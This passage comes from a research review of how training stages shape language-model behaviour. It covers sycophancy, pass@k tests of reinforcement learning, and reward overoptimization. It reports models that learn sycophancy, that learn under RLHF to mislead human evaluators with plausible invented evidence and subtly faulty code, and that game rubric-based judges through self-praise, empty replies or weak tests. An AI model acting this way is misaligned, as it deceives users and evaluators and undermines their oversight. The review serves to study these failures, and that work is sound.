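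Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) seem at first to contradict this result in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*. They also studied the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3, but looked at its internal activity. At 17 points in pretraining, they prompted the model to write as a sycophantic character and as the opposite, and took the average difference in activity as a "sycophancy direction". Adding this direction to the model's activity as it writes makes the text more sycophantic. A usable direction appeared within the first 0.22% of pretraining, and directions from early checkpoints still worked on the finished assistant. Their effect weakened after DPO, the stage at which Blank and colleagues saw sycophancy more than double.

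The two results are compatible because the steering experiment measures how much more sycophantic a model becomes when researchers intervene, not how often it gives in without intervention. Its prompts also put the model under no pressure. The early direction shows that a base model can represent a flatterer long before anyone trains it as an assistant, and post-training influences how readily the assistant acts like one.

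### After outcome rewards

In the Olmo and Tülu recipes, outcome rewards come last, after SFT and DPO. Blank and colleagues found that the sycophancy DPO had introduced in Olmo 3 remained stable through this stage. In Tülu-3, outcome rewards did not change the firmness of answers. In OLMo-2, the final model abandoned its answers somewhat more often than the DPO checkpoint did. Because this stage is fairly short and starts from a model that is already an assistant, these results don't show what outcome rewards would do to a base model.

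Reasoning models offer indirect evidence, since developers often train them heavily on outcomes. *Measuring Sycophancy of Language Models in Multi-turn Dialogues* (2025) compares 17 base, instruction-tuned and reasoning models from six families. The models had to hold a position in a debate, respond to unethical requests and notice false assumptions in questions. Within a family, reasoning-optimized models were up to 21.6% less sycophantic, and larger models were up to 81.4% less sycophantic.

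Both figures are upper limits, not averages, and a reasoning model such as DeepSeek-R1 usually differs from related models in more than the reward used to train it. Later papers also disagree about what the study found on ordinary post-training. Yao and colleagues report that the study found an increase in sycophancy, while De Marez and colleagues report that it found no clear effect.

Part of the benefit may come from the reasoning itself, whatever training produced it. *Beyond the Sycophancy Score* (2026) reports that when a model can solve a problem unaided, giving it the maximum room to reason replaces deference with correct answers. *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers* (Feng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) also found that step-by-step reasoning generally reduced sycophancy in the final answer. In some cases, however, the model sided with the user and supported the conclusion with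 faulty calculations or one-sided arguments, which made the sycophancy harder to spot.

*Talked Out of the Truth* (2026) also found sycophancy in recent reasoning models that handle both images and text. Under the most effective kind of single-message pressure, sycophancy appeared in the reasoning of the most robust model, Gemini 3 Flash Preview, 31% of the time, and in that of the most susceptible, GPT-5.4 Mini, 79% of the time. Both are commercial assistants trained with a mix of methods, so these figures can't be attributed to any one kind of reward.

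None of these studies compares the sycophancy of an RL-Zero model with that of its own base, and a search found no other study that does. The six Olmo 3 RL-Zero models would make this comparison fairly easy. The prompts would need a clear slot for the answer so that the base model gives one. The user should also sometimes object to a wrong answer, because a model that merely repeats its first letter would then stay wrong. A null result from these models would be weak evidence, since their training hardly changed their accuracy. A pair with a larger gain, such as R1-Zero and DeepSeek-V3-Base, would be more informative.

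The test should also include questions that no verifier can mark, because the covariance theorem makes no prediction about them.

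## Many-sample tests of whether outcome rewards teach anything new

Researchers have often compared RL-Zero models with their own base models in mathematics and programming to learn whether outcome rewards lead a model to solutions its base could not find, or only help it reach in fewer tries solutions the base would have found after enough attempts. This matters for creativity because a model that only needs fewer tries can be more reliable than its base without being more inventive.

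### Counting what a model solves in many attempts

The usual measure is pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ sampled answers is correct. If a model solves a problem with probability $p$ on each attempt, all $k$ attempts fail with probability $(1-p)^k$, so

$$\text{pass@}k=1-(1-p)^k,$$

averaged over the problems in the test. Nobody knows $p$ exactly. Researchers therefore draw $n$ answers, with $n$ at least as large as $k$, count the $c$ correct ones and compute

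$$1-\binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}.$$

The fraction is the share of all possible sets of $k$ answers, taken from the $n$, that contain no correct one. With 2 correct answers out of 10 and $k=5$, 56 of the 252 sets contain none, so the estimate is 78%. Putting $p=0.2$ into the first formula would give 67%, but that shortcut is too low on average. The estimate based on sets is unbiased, meaning it is right on average.

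A test with two problems shows how training can raise pass@1 and lower pass@k.

| Model | Problem 1 | Problem 2 | pass@1 | pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 30% | 2% | 16% | 86% |
| After training | 90% | 0.1% | 45% | 53% |

With 64 attempts, either model is almost certain to solve the first problem. The base model also solves the second 73% of the time, compared with only 6% for the trained model. The base model overtakes the trained model at the seventh attempt. The trained model is therefore the better choice for someone who asks once, but the base model is better for someone who can check 64 answers.

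### Sharpening without expansion

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this kind of crossing in many models. For mathematics they used RL-Zero models, mainly versions of Qwen2.5 (7, 14 and 32 billion parameters) and Llama 3.1 (8 billion). Most came from a project that trained them with GRPO and rewarded only correct answers, so the comparison isolates outcome training well. The test problems ranged from school-level questions in GSM8K to the AIME competition.

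The trained models did better at one attempt, but the base models overtook them on every benchmark as $k$ grew into the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of undergraduate problems in mathematics and science, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about nine percentage points at 128 attempts. Two other RL-Zero models, trained to do well on AIME, led their base models by nearly 30 points at one attempt and still fell behind as $k$ grew. The pattern also held in programming and visual reasoning, although most of those models had received other post-training before training on outcome rewards.

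Yue and colleagues also checked how probable the trained models' solutions were under the base models and concluded that the base models could already have written them. In their account, training improves the model's choice among solutions it could already produce but does not expand the range of problems it can solve. Six reinforcement learning algorithms gave similar results. Fine-tuning on a stronger model's solutions did expand the range of problems the model could solve.

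An ideal pass/fail filter would not produce this crossing, so real training must be losing solutions that the reward does not penalize.

### Which crossings survive a stricter test

Most of the published crossings are weaker evidence than they look on a graph. Yang (2026), in *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why*, points out that the estimates for neighbouring values of $k$ reuse the same answers, so separate error bars cannot establish that two curves cross. Establishing a crossing requires evidence of an early lead and a later deficit on the same problems. Only one of nine public models narrowly met that standard at the usual limits on answer length, and none did after a correction for the number of models tested. The nine included four that Yue and colleagues used.

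Length limits also distort the result. DeepScaleR, a reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters, started from a small Qwen model that had been trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1. With a limit of 8,000 tokens, 31% of the starting model's answers were cut off and counted as wrong, compared with 12% of DeepScaleR's, and the starting model never overtook DeepScaleR. With a limit of 32,000 tokens, few answers were cut off, and the starting model overtook DeepScaleR on the same 1,000 problems.

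On 1,060 fresh competition problems at the longer limit, two 1.5-billion-parameter models fell behind their shared starting model between about 10 and 60 attempts. Two 7-billion-parameter models showed no reliable loss. Yang then trained four versions of a 1.5-billion-parameter base model with GRPO and tested them on 3,000 new problems with up to 4,096 attempts each. All four fell behind the base model at around 200 attempts and stayed behind, while a version trained with SFT stayed ahead of the base model throughout. These controlled runs are better evidence for Yue's crossing than most of the original curves.

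On average, hard problems became easier after training. The trained model fell behind at large sample counts because of the 2–3% of problems that the starting model sometimes solved and the trained model never did. For example, the starting model solved each of two AIME problems 14 times in 128 attempts. After training, the model solved one of them 105 times and never solved the other.

On problems of the second kind, the trained models almost always finished their answers but usually gave the same wrong result, often the starting model's most common mistake. They still failed most of these problems when given up to 4,096 tokens of a correct solution. A solution with a probability of 1% appears within 256 attempts 92% of the time, but one with a probability of 0.01% appears only 2.5% of the time, so a few such problems are enough to change the shape of the whole curve.

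*There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026) proves that, under two assumptions, the base model overtakes any model whose pass@1 has improved once enough samples are drawn. One assumption is that training lowers the chance of solving the hardest problems. In simulations, the base model overtook the trained model in all 400 cases where this was true, and in none where the hardest problems kept a good alternative solution. The result therefore depends on how training affects a small group of problems, and developers may be able to influence that effect.

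### Training on problems the model fails

*ProRL* (Liu and colleagues, 2025) argues that the training runs Yue and colleagues studied were too short, and that prolonged, carefully controlled reinforcement learning does expand what a model can solve. The resulting model was one of the two small models that fell behind in Yang's test of fresh competition problems, and it also stopped solving one of the paired AIME problems. Longer training may have enabled the model to solve other kinds of task, but it did not prevent losses in mathematics.

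Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, make nearly the opposite diagnosis. The amount by which pass@k rises with a small improvement in $p$ is

$$\frac{d}{dp}\big[1-(1-p)^k\big]=k(1-p)^{k-1}.$$

At $k=256$, the derivative of pass@k with respect to $p$, the chance that a single sampled answer is correct, is 256 when $p$ is zero and less than a trillionth when $p$ is one in eight. Training typically samples eight answers per problem. If one of them is correct, pass@256 for that problem is probably already close to 100%, and further updates can only make the model favour its usual solutions more strongly.

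The team trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen base model on about 7,500 problems for 20 passes through the data. Over the last 15 passes, average pass@1 on two harder benchmarks rose from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. When the team instead updated the model only on problems where all eight attempts had failed, pass@256 rose above the base model's. Ordinary GRPO would learn nothing from these problems, but this version gave every failed attempt a reward of −1, which shifted probability from the sampled mistakes to answers the model had not yet tried.

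That result shows that outcome rewards can increase the number of problems solved in 256 attempts. It is less convincing as evidence of new abilities, because a model may be able to solve a problem it has failed eight times. If it has a 99% chance of solving a problem within 256 attempts, it will still fail the first eight 87% of the time. Much of the training therefore probably made rare solutions more common.

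Chen and colleagues also followed 265 problems that the base model had failed 256 times in a row. By the end of ordinary training, the model solved 38 of them at least once, but it no longer solved 152 other problems that the base model had solved. Chance accounts for some of both changes. If a model's ability has not changed, a single correct answer is equally likely to fall in the earlier or later set of samples, but five correct answers would all fall in the later set only 3% of the time. Only 3 of the 38 gains involved at least five correct answers, compared with 32 of the 152 losses, so the evidence that the model lost abilities is stronger than the evidence that it gained new ones.

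Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, combined outcome training with worked solutions from a teacher model. They first sampled each training problem 256 times to find those at or just beyond the model's limit. They then fine-tuned the model on 20 to 43 of the teacher's solutions, ran GRPO on problems of suitable difficulty, and repeated the cycle three times. Across five models, average pass@256 rose by 9.8 percentage points, while ordinary outcome training lowered it by 0.5 points. Of 538 cases in which a model had failed a test problem on all 256 attempts, 226 became solvable, and 38 new failures appeared.

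This was not outcome-only training, because it also used the teacher's solutions. Yue and colleagues had already found that imitating a stronger model extends a model's range, and the study did not test the worked solutions without reinforcement learning. Some of the starting scores also look too low. Qwen3-8B solved only 12% of the AIME 2025 problems within 256 attempts at each. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that Qwen3-8B-Base solved 68% of 120 AIME problems from 2022 to 2025 with the same number of attempts. The prompts or length limits in the curriculum study may have masked solutions that the models could already produce. If so, part of the gain came from learning to finish and present an answer.

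### A few decisions the base model would not make

Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base directly with GRPO, which raised its pass@1 on the 120 AIME problems from 10.0% to 19.3%. They then generated new answers with the base model, but wherever the two models' most likely next tokens differed, they inserted the trained model's choice. These tokens made up about 4% of the text and recovered 90.5% of the improvement.

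Forcing the base model to start with "Alright", as the trained model habitually did, was enough to recover 35% of the gain. Later choices contributed more. Most were ordinary changes of wording, with an occasional "Wait" before a check. Simple rules that forced the base model to write "Wait" at certain points cut its accuracy by more than half, so the benefit came from checking at the right points.

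This complicates the description of outcome training as "sharpening". If outcome training only made the base model's likely answers likelier, one could imitate it by raising the probability of every complete answer to a power and sampling from the result. When the team did this with a power of four, it recovered between 18% and 27% of the gain from outcome training on an easier mathematics benchmark and gave no consistent gain on AIME. Outcome rewards evidently favour correct continuations over merely likely ones, as the filter also predicts.

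With 256 attempts, the base and trained models solved almost the same share of problems, 61.6% and 61.4%. The hybrid solved 67.5%, a statistically reliable lead over the trained model but not over the base model. In 16 attempts at a problem, the base model produced an average of 15.6 different openings, the trained model 3.2 and the hybrid 9.7. The hybrid can thus use the trained model's useful decisions without all of its repetitiveness, although running two models at every step takes a lot of compute. Zhang and colleagues caution that the hybrid's results do not prove that training created solutions unavailable to the base model.

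### Whether the algorithm causes the narrowing

GRPO and similar methods often cause entropy collapse, in which a model's next-token probabilities concentrate on a few options. Ba, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning*, give an approximate formula for the change in entropy after one small update:

$$\Delta H\approx-\eta\,\mathrm{Cov}\big(\log p_a,\;p_aA_a\big).$$

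Here $p_a$ is the probability of option $a$, $A_a$ is its advantage and $\eta$ is the size of the step. Suppose a model chooses one option 80% of the time and another 20% of the time. If the 80% option has the positive advantage, the covariance is positive and entropy falls, whereas entropy rises if the 20% option has it. Since a competent model's most probable options are usually its better ones, entropy tends to fall during training.

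Low entropy alone doesn't explain the lost solutions. If it did, raising the sampling temperature should recover them, but when Zhang and colleagues tested their trained model at 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, pass@256 was highest at 0.6. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) argues against preserving entropy on every problem, because easy problems benefit from sharpening and only those at the edge of the model's ability need the extra variety.

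Evolution strategies offer a way to keep the reward and change the algorithm. Software makes $N$ copies of the model, adds a different random change $\epsilon_i$ to the weights of each, and scores the copies with the verifier. It then moves the original weights $\theta$ towards the changes that scored well:

$$\theta\leftarrow\theta+\alpha\,\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}z_i\epsilon_i,$$

where $z_i$ is the copy's score relative to the others and $\alpha$ sets the size of the update. No step reinforces the particular tokens that the model happened to sample.

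Ba and colleagues trained three assistants on GSM8K, using GRPO and evolution strategies separately, and tested them on six tasks. In 15 of the 18 comparisons, pass@16 and pass@32 were both lower after GRPO than before training. With evolution strategies, average pass@32 rose slightly for all three assistants. For the Llama model, it rose from 78.6% to 80.4%, whereas GRPO reduced it to 77.0%. *Beyond the Best Guess* (2026) also reports higher pass@k with evolution strategies than with reinforcement learning, in models of up to 32 billion parameters.

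So the same kind of reward can narrow a model more or less, depending on the training method. However, the models also learned less with evolution strategies, the method that narrowed them less. The Llama model's average pass@1 rose by 1.8 points with evolution strategies and by 3.0 with GRPO, and the largest model's fell slightly with evolution strategies. A fair test would compare the methods at equal pass@1 and use far more than 32 attempts.

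Replay experiments test whether models trained with GRPO lose solutions because they stop sampling them. *Preserving Reasoning Diversity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards via Adaptive Replay* (Li, Galhotra and Cardie, 2026) reports a simulation in which two groups of correct answers earned equal rewards. In 92% of runs, one group became so rare that a batch contained fewer than one example of it on average. That group recovered within the next 200 updates in only 2.6% of those runs.

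Their remedy stores up to three different correct solutions per problem, all written by the starting model. When training makes a stored solution less likely than it was initially, the method also trains the model to imitate that solution, focusing on the tokens that have lost the most probability. In a 1.5-billion-parameter assistant, average pass@1 rose from 36.7% to 41.2%, compared with 37.9% under GRPO, and pass@8 rose from 59.9% to 61.1%, compared with 60.2%. With this method, at most 4% of the starting model's correct solutions became ten or more times less likely. Because the method adds no solutions from outside the model, the result suggests that much of the forgetting under GRPO is avoidable and does not improve accuracy.

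Directly rewarding variety is riskier. In the same study, one such method made almost every equation in a half-billion-parameter model's answers different, but the model's average pass@1 fell from 20.9% to 5.3%. Chen and colleagues had more success by putting most of the training weight on problems with few or no correct attempts. Their method matched or exceeded the base model's pass@256 on four benchmarks, though its pass@1 was lower than GRPO's. Stopping training after five passes through the data also recovered much of the loss.

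### How rare solutions disappear from a varied model

The RL-Zero models in the Olmo 3 study kept 93% of their base model's semantic diversity, but they could still have lost rare solutions. The measure compares pairs of answers, and a rare solution appears in very few pairs.

Suppose a base model uses five methods on a problem. Four are equally common and never work, while the fifth always works but is used in only 2% of attempts. Two random attempts use different methods 76% of the time. If training cuts the fifth method to 0.1% of attempts and divides the lost share equally among the other four, this measure of diversity falls only to 75%, but the chance of solving the problem at least once in 64 attempts falls from 73% to 6%.

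Averaging over problems also hides losses. A model that kept all its variety on 97 of 100 problems but repeated a single wrong answer on each of the other three would keep about 97% of its average diversity. Yang found roughly this pattern. The Olmo 3 study also drew only 16 answers per prompt, and a method with a 2% chance of appearing in each answer would be missing from most sets of 16.

### Problems that more samples cannot settle

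A correct final answer may be a lucky guess. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so random guessing would solve 23% of the problems within 256 attempts and 64% within 1,024. Lucky guesses probably help base models more, because their wrong answers are more scattered. Yue and colleagues checked the reasoning by hand on GSM8K problems that the models rarely solved. The base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. On the hardest AIME problems, the base model had one for five of six, and the trained model for four of six. This is reassuring, but the sample is very small. Lucky guesses are less likely on coding problems, because a program must pass every test.

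Failure is also ambiguous, because a model that fails all 256 attempts at a problem could still have a true success rate as high as 1.2%, at the usual 95% confidence level. No finite number of failures shows that a model cannot solve a problem, and with enough attempts even random tokens would spell out a proof. The claim that a solution was "already in the base model" is therefore meaningful only for a number of attempts that someone could realistically run.

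That restriction matters most for long tasks. A base model that gets each step right 80% of the time would complete a 100-step task about once in five billion attempts. If training raised the rate for each step to 99%, the model would succeed 37% of the time. One could call this sharpening, since the base model could already do every step, but no feasible pass@k test would be likely to record a success by the base model. Models trained partly on outcomes have since solved open problems in mathematics, and curves from short competition questions could not have shown whether they would.

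## Experiments that train on human approval

Developers usually change the data, prompts and reward together between saved checkpoints, so it is hard to tell which change affected the model. Experimenters who control the approval signal can hold everything else fixed and train the model harder to win approval. Nearly all of the models in these experiments had already been through SFT, so the results show what training on approval adds to an assistant, rather than the total difference from a base model.

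### A reward model in place of the raters

Testing whether a rising reward means better answers requires many human judgements. To avoid collecting them, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a reward model in place of human judges. They treated the scores of a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project as the truth and called it the "gold" model. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always preferring the one it scored higher. The team trained much smaller proxy reward models on these labels, optimized a language model against each proxy, and checked the results with the gold model.

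They optimized with PPO, mostly without a KL penalty, and separately with best-of-$n$ sampling, which draws $n$ answers and returns the one that the proxy scores highest, without changing the model's weights. With both methods, the gold score rose at first and then fell, even though the proxy score kept climbing. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

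Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimized model and the original. The gold scores followed two simple curves:

$$R_{\text{bon}}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta\log d).$$

Here $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are fitted coefficients, and this $\beta$ is unrelated to the weight on the KL penalty. Roughly, $\alpha$ is the rate at which early optimization improves the answers, and $\beta$ is the rate at which further optimization makes them worse. Setting the slope to zero gives a peak at $d=\alpha/2\beta$ for best-of-n and at $d=e^{\alpha/\beta-1}$ for reinforcement learning.

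For best-of-n, the divergence equals $\log n-(n-1)/n$. With invented values of 1 for $\alpha$ and 0.25 for $\beta$, the gold score peaks at 1.0 when the proxy picks from about 147 answers. It falls to 0.95 with 1,000 answers and 0.66 with 60,000. Gao and colleagues chose the real curve from data with up to 1,000 answers and then tested it successfully at 60,000.

"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" attributes the coefficients $\alpha$ and $\beta$ to different faults in the proxy. Part of any high proxy score is luck, so the gold score rises more slowly than the proxy score from the start, which lowers $\alpha$. The later decline, which $\beta$ describes, comes from answers unlike any in the proxy's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in that data, the proxy keeps giving them higher scores even when the extra length no longer helps. Larger proxies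 and more training comparisons reduced the loss in gold score, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance.

A KL penalty stopped the model earlier on the same curve but did not raise the gold score at a given distance. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that earlier work found the same rise and fall in direct preference methods, which do not use a separate reward model.

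This experiment defined a good answer as one the gold model preferred, so a rater's taste for flattery could not count as an error. All of the damage came from differences between the proxy's preferences and the gold model's. In real preference training, what raters approve can also differ from what is true, and Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their setup leaves this out.

### What raters reward

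*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) examined which features of an answer predict human preference, using comparisons that Anthropic had collected to make its assistants helpful. GPT-4 compared 15,000 pairs of answers on 23 features, such as which was more truthful or more assertive, and a regression used those features to predict which answer people chose. The regression was correct on 71.3% of new pairs, about as often as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data. Agreement with the user's beliefs was consistently one of the best predictors that people would prefer an answer. Truthful answers were also more likely to be preferred.

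No single feature moved the probability of winning by more than about six percentage points, but optimization magnifies this effect. A 56% chance of winning corresponds to a reward advantage of 0.24. With a KL weight of 0.1, the exponential tilt would multiply the odds of the favoured answer by 11.

Later work suggests the bias is less consistent. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) examined three preference datasets with a grader that considered whether the user's claim was valid. Preferred answers were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common, and the largest margins often occurred where agreement was appropriate. A dataset can therefore reward agreement overall while giving little reward for agreeing with errors.

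Sharma and colleagues also tested how sycophancy changed as answers were optimised more strongly against the reward model used to train Claude 2. Anthropic had trained this reward model partly on human and partly on AI judgements. When the researchers used it to pick the best of up to 32 answers, the chosen answers gave in less often to a user's mistaken guess and less often repeated a user's misattribution of a poem. During the reinforcement learning that produced Claude 2, however, repeated misattributions became more common, as did feedback slanted towards the user's own opinion of a text. The model was already somewhat sycophantic when reinforcement learning began.

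The team then wrote replies to 266 common misconceptions. The reward model preferred a persuasive sycophantic reply to a bare correction 95% of the time. It usually preferred a correction that came with an explanation, but on the hardest misconceptions it still chose the sycophantic reply in 45% of cases. Crowd-workers who could not look anything up also sometimes chose sycophantic replies, and did so more often as the misconceptions got harder. These workers did not hold the mistaken beliefs themselves, so their errors came from trouble telling which reply was right rather than from a wish to be agreed with.

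### Predicting the direction of change

The covariance theorem of Shapira and colleagues leads us to expect mixed results like these, since it allows agreement to rise on one prompt and fall on another. To test this, they had a model write 64 answers to each prompt that sided with the user and 64 that corrected the user, and scored all 128 with public reward models. The answers that sided with the user had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of prompts, the share mentioned earlier. This share was similar for reward models of 0.4, 3 and 7 billion parameters, and slightly higher when the user challenged an earlier answer than when the user suggested an answer.

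They then divided the prompts by whether the reward favoured agreement and applied best-of-n sampling to a separate SFT model. As $n$ grew, the selected answers became more sycophantic on prompts where the reward favoured agreement and less sycophantic on the others. The scores used to divide the prompts came from another model's answers, so the division was not fitted to the answers it predicted.

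The 30–40% figure is less certain than the direction of change. Different instructions produced the two sets of answers, and Shapira and colleagues acknowledge that the reward models may have scored the agreeing set higher for its encouraging style. Some of the listed prompts also contain no error for the model to endorse. In one template the user suggests the correct answer, and in one example the user guesses that the model's favourite colour is blue.

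A model trained with PPO was also more sycophantic than the SFT model it started from. This fits the theory only loosely, because the model was an existing public checkpoint and the team did not train it on the rewards they had measured.

### More approval without more accuracy

A model can also win approval by means other than agreeing with the evaluator. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) studied two tasks in which the evaluator had no opinion for the model to agree with. In one, a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. An evaluator then had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the other, a model of the same size wrote programs, and computing students had ten minutes to test each one. The team compared each model after SFT with the same model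 after PPO.

| Task and reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong answers they accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward model fitted to judgements of similar arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, reward model fitted to public chatbot ratings | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, reward for passing two simple tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

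Accuracy barely increased in any of the three. After training with the first reward, evaluators were wrong more than half the time. In programming, approval and evaluators' error rate rose by almost the same amount, so nearly all of the extra approval must have gone to programs that did not work.

The evaluators spent slightly longer on the programs written after PPO and ran slightly more tests on them. But the trained model's programs were harder to read and had fewer of the obvious errors that evaluators look for first, and the faulty ones often passed every test an evaluator wrote. On the passages, both models invented evidence, but the trained model's evidence was more plausible and it contradicted itself less.

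Wen and colleagues also ran the same kind of training with true correctness as the reward. Accuracy improved, and wrong answers misled people far less often. Because the algorithm stayed the same, this comparison isolates the effect of the reward better than any set of released checkpoints. In the programming experiment, however, the reward came from an automatic check that Wen and colleagues designed to imitate a hurried human. By the definitions used here, that is outcome training with a weak verifier, so the result shows the effect of a shallow check, whether a person or a program carries it out.

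### Rubrics and language-model judges

Developers increasingly use a language model as the judge instead of a hurried human. Often, each prompt comes with a rubric that lists weighted criteria, such as facts that a medical answer ought to mention. The judge marks each criterion as met or not met, and the weighted share of criteria met becomes the reward.

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen assistant this way on medical and scientific questions, with either a weak or a strong judge. Three leading models from different companies rechecked the marks. Every 25 steps, the team measured the share of criteria newly credited by the training judge that all three models rejected. Under the weak judge, that share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. Under the strong judge, it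 stayed between 15% and 28% without an upward trend. The weak judge typically credited a two-part criterion when the answer covered only one part, or credited a claim that the answer only implied.

A strong judge did not solve the problem, because the rubrics were incomplete. When the three leading models compared medical answers using the rubric, they preferred the trained assistant on 85.8% of prompts. Without the rubric, the same models preferred the assistant as it was before training on 78.4%. Training had made the answers more complete, but also longer, less relevant and less accurate. About 90% of the rubric weight rewarded answers for including something, while under 9% penalized errors or other faults. Every grader was a language model, and Mahmoud and colleagues trained only once in each setting, but the reversal in the same judges' preferences is unlikely to be due to chance.

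Some of the tricks models learn in order to please a judge closely resemble flattery. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) added a bonus to a judge's score for one superficial feature at a time, such as self-praise, blessing phrases or particular words. The 4-billion-parameter model they trained learned to exploit the bonus in six of eight settings. Ordinary training raised its score on a health benchmark from 42.8 to 47.4, but training with a bonus for self-praise lowered it to 36.1. Exploitation began between steps 68 and 478, and it tended to begin later when the rewarded feature rarely appeared in good answers.

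Judges that compare an answer with a known solution have weaknesses too, and *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) found that many of them accept replies with no content. Whether a model finds such a flaw depends on how often it already tries the trick that exploits it. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) multiplied that rate by how often the judge accepts the trick. In a batch of 256 answers, a trick that the model tries 2% of the time and the judge accepts 60% of the time earns about three rewards. One that the model tries 0.5% of the time earns about one, even if the judge accepts it 95% of the time. In all 12 of the main runs where the model exploited the judge, the trick with the highest product before training took over first. The trick with the highest acceptance rate took over first in only six.

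The researchers had taught the model these tricks during SFT because the original model almost never produced them. When they left the tricks out of SFT, they saw no exploitation. As in the exponential tilt, the reward could only amplify behaviour the model already produced.

### Sycophancy as a hack of approval

These experiments support treating much of sycophancy as reward hacking aimed at human approval. Developers want true and useful answers but can only reward answers that somebody likes. Agreeing with the user is an easy way to earn that reward without giving a better answer. By the reasoning of Lyu and colleagues, it should be among the first such tricks a model learns in training, since SFT models already agree with users often. When a language model replaces the person as judge, the tricks that earn reward change from siding with the user to ticking off criteria, but scores still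 rise without a rise in quality.

Training a model on human approval does not always give people what they want. Wen's evaluators wanted the truth, since they earned twice as much for a correct verdict on the passage questions as for a wrong one, but they approved more false answers after the model was trained on human approval. Shapira and colleagues describe sycophancy as a feature of people's preferences, not a failure of the reward model. That may be fair for feedback on a poem, where a model that agrees is giving people what they chose if they prefer agreement.

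The claim covers only the sycophancy that training on human approval adds, not sycophancy that a model picks up in pretraining, in SFT, or from preference pairs that no person judged, as in Olmo 3.

### Better comparisons and explicit penalties

If the approval signal is at fault, a better signal should remove the problem. Several results support this. Claude 2's reward model made less sycophantic best-of-n choices when a request for truthfulness was added to the conversation it read. In the Olmo 3 experiments, swapping the preference labels nearly eliminated abandoned answers. Gao and colleagues calculate that collecting fresh comparisons during training should delay the decline in true quality, but they did not test this.

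More comparisons of the same kind would mainly help the reward model match its raters' judgments. On the hardest misconceptions, Sharma and colleagues let Claude 2's reward model choose among 4,096 answers from a model instructed to be sycophantic, and about 75% of the chosen answers were still sycophantic. A perfect judge of truthfulness would have reduced this to about 25%. Closing that difference requires raters who know more or have more help, because unaided crowd-workers were least reliable on these questions.

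*Rubric Dropout* (2026) reports that hiding a random part of the judge's rubric at each training step raised a stronger judge's scores by up to 3% on one benchmark and 7% on another, and narrowed the gap between the two judges.

There is less evidence for an explicit penalty. Shapira and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Papadatos and Freedman, in which subtracting a measure of agreement from the reward reduced sycophancy under best-of-n sampling. They have not tested their own minimal penalty, so it is unknown how much it would worsen the rest of an assistant's behaviour. Detecting the problem may be harder. Wen and colleagues tried a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity, which had been nearly perfect at detecting a deliberately planted fault in another model. It did little better than guessing on the models that had learned to mislead through ordinary RLHF.

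Any such penalty requires developers to know that the user is wrong. When they know this, they could reward correctness directly, as Wen and colleagues did. None of these experiments tested a penalty on questions without a known answer.

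## Experiments that train on automatic checks

An automatic check doesn't reward flattery, but it rewards any wrong answer that passes. The filter result and the conjecture about loss functions differ on whether training only carries over the starting model's cheats or also produces new ones. Researchers test this by training models against checks with known faults, then rescoring the answers with a stricter check that doesn't affect training. Nearly all of these experiments start from assistants that had already had SFT, and sometimes preference training, so inherited cheating may not come from the base model.

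### Wrong programs that keep their share

MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, has about three tests per task, and some wrong programs pass all of them. A later project, MBPP+, generated about 105 extra tests per task. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) used the two suites to measure how weak tests affect training. Zhang used GRPO to train a 1.5-billion-parameter coding assistant on 250 of the tasks, without a KL penalty. Five runs based the reward on the original tests, and five matching runs based it only on the extra tests. Zhang preregistered the comparison, fixing the main measures and the criteria for judging them before the results existed.

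After 400 steps, the models trained on the extra tests solved 0.20 percentage points more of the unfamiliar tasks than the models trained on the original tests. The upper confidence limit on that difference was 0.75 points, half the margin Zhang had set in advance. The weak original tests inflated the reward by 8.4 points during training, but the models learned about as much from them.

Programs that passed the original tests but failed the extra ones made up 14.5% of rewarded answers in the first quarter of training and 15.2% in the last, a change too small to distinguish from zero. Zhang audited all 2,821 of these programs and confirmed that about 48% were wrong. Many of the others had failed for reasons such as faulty extra tests, invalid inputs or time limits.

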